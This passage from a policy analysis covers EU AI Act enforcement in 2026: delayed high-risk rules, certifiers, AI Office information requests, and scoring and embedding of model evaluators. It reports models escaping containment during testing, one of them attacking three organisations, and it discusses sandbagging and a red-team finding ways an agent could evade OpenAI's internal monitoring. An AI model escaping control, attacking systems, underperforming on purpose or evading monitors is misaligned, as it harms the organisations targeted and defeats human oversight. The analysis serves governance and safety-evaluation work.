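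In a joint statement of March 2026, several business organisations had asked for this approach in all sectors that already had product safety laws, but they got it in full only for machinery. For the other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Formally, the level of protection must not fall. How much changes for manufacturers will depend on how the Commission judges equivalence, over which it has considerable discretion.

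The Omnibus also confirms that including high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. A toy maker that could assess its own toy before adding AI can still do so afterwards, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's requirements.

Because of that condition, the clarification would not help the toy maker if the product rules applied today. Those standards don't exist yet, so the toy maker could not meet the condition and would have to use a notified body. Manufacturers therefore need the missing standards even more than providers of CV rankers do.

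Two smaller changes also affect who needs a certificate. AI in a product no longer counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference. If a system is both a regulated product and listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product procedure. For example, a medical device that recognises emotions goes through only the medical device procedure.

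### The Commission as certifier

Recital 35 makes the Commission responsible for assessing certain systems before sale, which is new in the AI Act. It applies to systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. Article 75 gives the AI Office two groups of systems to supervise:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group
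- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that constitute one

Most of these systems, which include the leading developers' chatbots, never need a certificate. The CV ranker, for instance, uses internal control even if its maker also trained the language model inside it.

Article 43 provides for outside assessment of biometric systems and AI in regulated products. Article 75 covers systems that a company builds on its own model, but excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The only systems in this group that may need outside assessment are those for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. They do not need it if the provider can follow a full set of harmonised standards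 and chooses internal control.

The exclusion for products doesn't extend to the very large platforms. A symptom checker that counts as a medical device and is built into a search engine might therefore need the Commission's assessment too. Such cases will probably be rare, so in practice the Commission's new task concerns a small number of biometric systems.

The Omnibus doesn't settle who must assess systems that companies sell to the police. The exclusion covers systems that law enforcement authorities provide, and a company that sells to them is not such an authority. If that company built its face-search product on its own general-purpose model, Article 75 would make the AI Office responsible for the assessment, but Article 43 assigns it to a public supervisor, usually the data protection authority.

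Notified bodies do the testing for the Commission, which can withdraw the task immediately if a body does the work badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

Under the Act, a provider usually chooses its notified body, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Here the Commission assigns the work, so a certifier gains nothing by being known as lenient. The provider still pays, but it can't switch to another certifier. This arrangement is better than the usual one, and it's a pity that lawmakers adopted it for so few systems. It doesn't relieve the shortage of certifiers, however, because the Commission can only use bodies that member states have designated under the Act.

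### The case for the delay

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because, without standards and national authorities, companies would have paid more to comply than lawmakers had expected and countries might have applied the same rules differently (recitals 2 and 40). The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, out of total savings of up to €429.5 million a year from all its proposed changes to the Act.

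Industry groups largely agreed on a delay but disagreed on how to set the new dates. The small-business association SME United wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates and proposed the ones that lawmakers adopted. During the Commission's consultation, small and medium-sized firms asked for more guidance and support rather than changes to the law.

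The best argument for delay is that internal control depends on strict checks after sale, which a country without a working authority could not carry out. A provider there could have signed its own declaration in August 2026 with very little risk of anyone reading the file.

### The objections

In November 2025, civil society organisations and trade unions asked the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the Act. They saw reopening it as part of a wider retreat from digital rights. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and argued that the proposals went far beyond the targeted changes the Commission had described.

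Critics also objected to the Commission's decision not to carry out a separate impact assessment. The Commission considered the amendments technical, which is hard to accept for a change that postpones the Act's central requirements by more than a year. It estimated what businesses would save, but nobody estimated what job applicants or borrowers might lose during the delay.

The objectors had some success on other points. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Without an entry in the database, an authority might never learn that such a system exists. The European data protection authorities, civil society groups and an association of doctors opposed the change. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

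The critics could have stressed more that most Annex III systems don't need outside certification. Lawmakers could have postponed that requirement for biometrics and let internal control begin on time. Companies supplying systems to employers and banks would have had to test them and record the results, which inspectors could have read even a year later. The work would have been less consistent without standards, and small firms would have found it hard, but job and loan applicants would have had some protection in 2026.

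### Did the certifiers lack capacity?

In 2021 the Commission limited outside assessment partly because it doubted that auditors had the necessary expertise. The postponement supports that decision in one respect, because two years after the Act entered into force, the EU still didn't have a working certification system even for a handful of biometric uses. If lawmakers had followed the data protection authorities and required outside assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule, many more companies would have been waiting for the same few certifiers.

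The delay is weak evidence about whether certifiers are competent, because even a qualified firm could not get a designation if its country had no notifying authority. Lawmakers justified the new dates in recital 40 by citing missing standards, guidance and national authorities. They did not mention a lack of expertise among certifiers.

Self-assessment was not quicker to introduce, either. The firm with the CV ranker must meet its duties from the same day as the face-recognition company. The CV-ranker firm was waiting for standards and a national authority to supervise it, and both would have been missing however lawmakers had divided the work between self-assessment and notified bodies in 2021.

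The applications for designation due by January 2028 should give better evidence about certifiers' capacity, at least for AI in products. By then certifiers should have authorities to apply to. If few apply, or many fail because they know too little about AI, the Commission's doubts will look well founded.

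## Supervision of general-purpose models since August 2026

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Over the next four months the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies and examined two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, more closely. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, fines or evaluations of models under Article 92.

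### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found a little misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office now expects a provider to have classified its model, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way.

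Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Sending similar questions to so many companies at once makes it easier to notice when a provider leaves out a risk that its competitors all describe. But the answers still come from the providers. The Office needs other sources to recognise a false answer, so it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful, because an engineer who ran a worrying test knows whether the company left it out of its Model Report.

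The firm with the CV ranker could use the channel for downstream companies if its supplier concealed a known bias in the language model. It might hesitate because the supplier could raise prices or cut off the firm's access. For this reason, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The rules the Commission adopted in July protect business secrets and "other confidential information" but don't specifically mention complainants' identities.

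The Office also draws on the scientific panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control, how well people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. At its next regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel began to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its most concrete contribution so far is suggesting questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

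### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says that both companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews covered the case under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

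The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

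These are good questions for a regulator that relies on self-assessment. The first covers facts that the companies may not have published. The regulator can use the last to check whether a company changes its risk assessment after a failure, as signatories of the Code have promised to do.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it opens proceedings, it must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response before imposing a fine. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to ten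 years in total.

The main legal obstacle is that both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers testing. The companies can point to the exemption for research and testing before release. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

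The Commission's position seems fairly strong for a model that the company intended to sell in the EU. Its guidelines apply the duties to such a model from the main training run onwards, and a risk assessment would be of little use if it ignored what the model did in testing. The exemption is much better suited to a prototype that the company never meant to release. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts may have to settle the question.

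### What the Commission may examine

If written answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but the Act describes only in general terms what access the Office can request. The Commission published a draft regulation on the details on 12 March 2026 and adopted it on 20 July. The regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

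Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can request access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. Access can include everything the provider's own employees may see, and the provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission must specify in its decision what it wants and by when.

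This depth of access matters in cases like that of the American company whose filter let through a few requests for help with a dangerous chemical. Through an API, the Commission's testers could count how often they got past the filter. With the model's parameters, they could train it to stop refusing and measure how much information about the chemical it can provide, which is roughly what someone who stole the model could get from it. They could also look for signs that the model was performing below its ability.

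The Commission can tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. The Code similarly protects the test questions of external evaluators. Employee-level access to a company's systems comes fairly close to an inspection, though the regulation doesn't give officials a general right to enter its offices.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a procurement procedure or pick members of the scientific panel directly. The provider can object that an expert lacks independence or competence but doesn't choose the expert.

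Uuk supported the access rules but thought the draft too lenient on experts' independence. Under the draft, the Commission would consider experts' contracts with providers over the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years. The draft also overlooked research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards, any of which can make an expert dependent on a company even without a contract.

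However, Uuk didn't want strict rules straight away, because so few people can evaluate these models and many of them work for the developers. Under his proposal, experts could come directly from industry until August 2028, as long as they had cut their current ties. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous year would be excluded. He also proposed that experts should not join a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, to discourage them from reporting favourable findings in the hope of a job.

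The Commission accepted some of these suggestions. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The adopted articles on experts set no waiting period before an expert can join a provider, which seems a mistake because a developer can offer far more than a public body. The articles on evaluations also do not set a minimum length for an evaluation or require the Commission to publish its findings.

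Article 5(3) of the Commission's regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is an important addition because the Act left unclear whether the Commission could stop a first release. A provider could challenge the power by arguing that a ban on release goes well beyond the provisions under which the Commission adopted the regulation, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

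The Commission can order these measures only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called the restriction arbitrary, but it remains in the adopted version. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, it would seem to lose this power over the conduct under investigation just when it has become more confident that something is wrong. It could still request corrective measures under Article 93.

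### Scoring the evaluators

The Commission will probably examine only a few models itself, so supervision depends heavily on the external evaluators that providers hire under the Code. These evaluators must be qualified and independent, but providers initially decide whether they are. The AI Office now plans to score the evaluators.

It announced a workshop on the subject in June, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Applicants needed experience in evaluating systemic risks or a record of influential work on AI governance. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanies the workshop report of 21 October, describes two groups of criteria:

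- Qualification: the evaluator should know the field concerned, such as biology or hacking, and have the skills to test models for systemic risks.
- Independence: the evaluator should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns. They asked the Office to clarify the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in the report, adding that its views could change as the field develops.

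Financial independence is the hardest criterion to score. A score can reflect the difference between an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one developer and one that earns 60% better than a pass or fail can. But a strict rule against accepting money from developers could leave only a handful of evaluators, funded by governments or charities. Uuk's point about free computing time and research grants also applies here.

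The Office also has to decide how to combine the criteria. If it added up the points, an evaluator's excellent hackers could offset its dependence on the company it was testing. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this. The Office might publish only part of the method, since its stated aim is to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system. Secrecy would make the system harder to game but a low score harder to contest.

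The scores would serve a similar purpose to the designation of notified bodies, but they differ in almost every other respect. The Commission's tasks in designation include numbering the bodies, publishing a list of them and investigating those that seem incompetent (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024).

| | Notified body | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding rules in the Act | The voluntary Code and the AI Office's criteria |
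| Who judges the assessor | A national authority; other member states and the Commission can object | The provider at first; the AI Office when it checks compliance |
| Main criteria | Competence, independence, confidentiality and liability insurance | Knowledge of the risk, testing skill, security and independence from the provider |
| Approval before starting work | Compulsory | Not required by the Code |
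| Public record | An identification number and a place on the Commission's list | None under the Code |
| Loss of status | Suspension, restriction or withdrawal | No formal status to lose |
| Who chooses the assessor | Usually the provider | The provider |
| Result | A certificate or a refusal | Findings for the provider's Model Report |
| Power to block release | Yes, by refusing the certificate | None |

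The score's main effect would be indirect. The AI Office judges whether a signatory has followed the Code, so a company that hired a low-scoring evaluator could expect the Office to give the results little weight or to conclude that the company had broken its commitment. That risk may be enough to steer careful companies towards better evaluators. It would have less effect on companies that haven't signed the Code, since they can try to show compliance without an external evaluator.

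Scoring has some advantages over designation. A single office would apply the same criteria to every evaluator, whereas notified bodies depend on national authorities, some of which were set up late. The Office receives the Model Reports, so it can compare an evaluator's findings with what later happens to the model. It can also revise its criteria without amending a law.

Even an evaluator with a perfect score couldn't certify a model or stop its release. The Commission's new interim power doesn't change this, because the Commission must first find signs of an infringement and decide to act.

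### How much access evaluators get

Even a highly qualified evaluator can judge only what the company lets it see. In April 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3. It warned that the tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that METR could not have detected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

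This was common. Uuk cites *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and co-authors (January 2026), as evidence that external evaluators typically work through an API. They send the model a question and read its answer, but they can't examine its parameters or the calculations inside it. Such a test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, because the tester has seen it happen, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't.

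In a more recent test with deeper access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks in 2026 examining the system OpenAI used to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided that monitoring. The researchers also learned that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which are training runs in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

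Nobody could have found that gap by querying a model through an API, because it lay in the company's procedures, not in a model's answers. The researchers also took less than the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, so depth of access seems to have mattered more than duration. But this is one case at a company that agreed to the test, and OpenAI might have extended its monitoring anyway, so we can't infer how often deeper access would change a release decision.

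### Evaluators inside the companies

In the breaches of summer 2026, the models escaped while the companies were still testing them, so certification before sale would not have prevented the breaches. To prevent them, an outside evaluator would have had to be inside the companies during testing. This is the idea behind embedded evaluation, which gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

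More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. They asked every frontier developer to embed evaluators under five conditions. Several leading developers had already publicly called for such arrangements.

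The condition on independence bars evaluators from being owned by a developer, doing other significant business with it or accepting payment that depends on their findings. They could still accept a fixed fee, so a company could reward a friendly evaluator by renewing its contract. The condition on retaliation partly addresses this by calling for funding that continues even if the findings embarrass the company.

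The signatories also wanted companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data, and to be able to talk to staff in private. Evaluators should also be free to inform the company's board promptly, and to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which the company may redact only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets and security details.

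Many of the signatories run organisations that evaluate models, so they would gain work and influence if companies agreed. The conditions are still reasonable, and most would also limit what the evaluators could do. The signatories added that embedding should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced agreements that meet some of the conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

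According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Using four evaluators fits the request for different viewpoints better than using one. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters a great deal, because an evaluator allowed to examine only the monitoring system might not be free to trace a problem into the training data.

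The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals on most of the issues the agreements leave to the companies. It asks how evaluators should widen the scope if they find something unexpected, and who settles the dispute if the company refuses. It also asks on what grounds a company may delay or redact a report, and whether readers should be told if the missing material affects the conclusions. Other questions are whether individual evaluators should rotate, and whether there should be public tiers of qualification, possibly awarded by the Office.

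Public tiers would be closer to designation than anything the EU now has for model evaluators. The workshop can't create duties, but it could have legal consequences. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with protocols that reflect the state of the art, and the Office is asking experts what state-of-the-art embedded evaluation looks like. If the experts broadly agree, a provider that gives outside evaluators only API access may find it harder to argue that its evaluation meets the standard.

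Evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to adopt its views, a risk that rotating them would reduce. They also depend on the company's goodwill, whereas the Commission can demand employee-level access by law. The two could work well together, because embedded evaluators are more likely to notice a problem early and the Commission can insist on answers if the company tries to limit what the evaluators see.

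### Staff and pace

Critics doubt that the Commission can use these powers properly. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, found enforcement "not on the level" he wanted. Voss thought the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. According to Uuk, The New York Times blamed limited staff and money, and reported that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people.

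Other counts are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report by AI Founders. AI Founders predicts that such a small team will respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The August requests went to more companies than that prediction suggests, but reading 30 companies' answers is much less work than testing their models.

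In November, the think tank The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about computing power and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk lists two members of the European Parliament among the letter's supporters.

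Uuk also reported in October that Virkkunen, in remarks about international AI rules, said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. Before the powers took effect, she had said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. She also pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

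The complaint about pace is hard to judge after four months. The AI Office sent its first requests about three weeks after gaining its powers. A case that tests the research exemption needs careful preparation to survive in court, and more staff wouldn't resolve the legal question. The complaint about staffing is more convincing. METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, while the Office has about 40 to supervise every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market.
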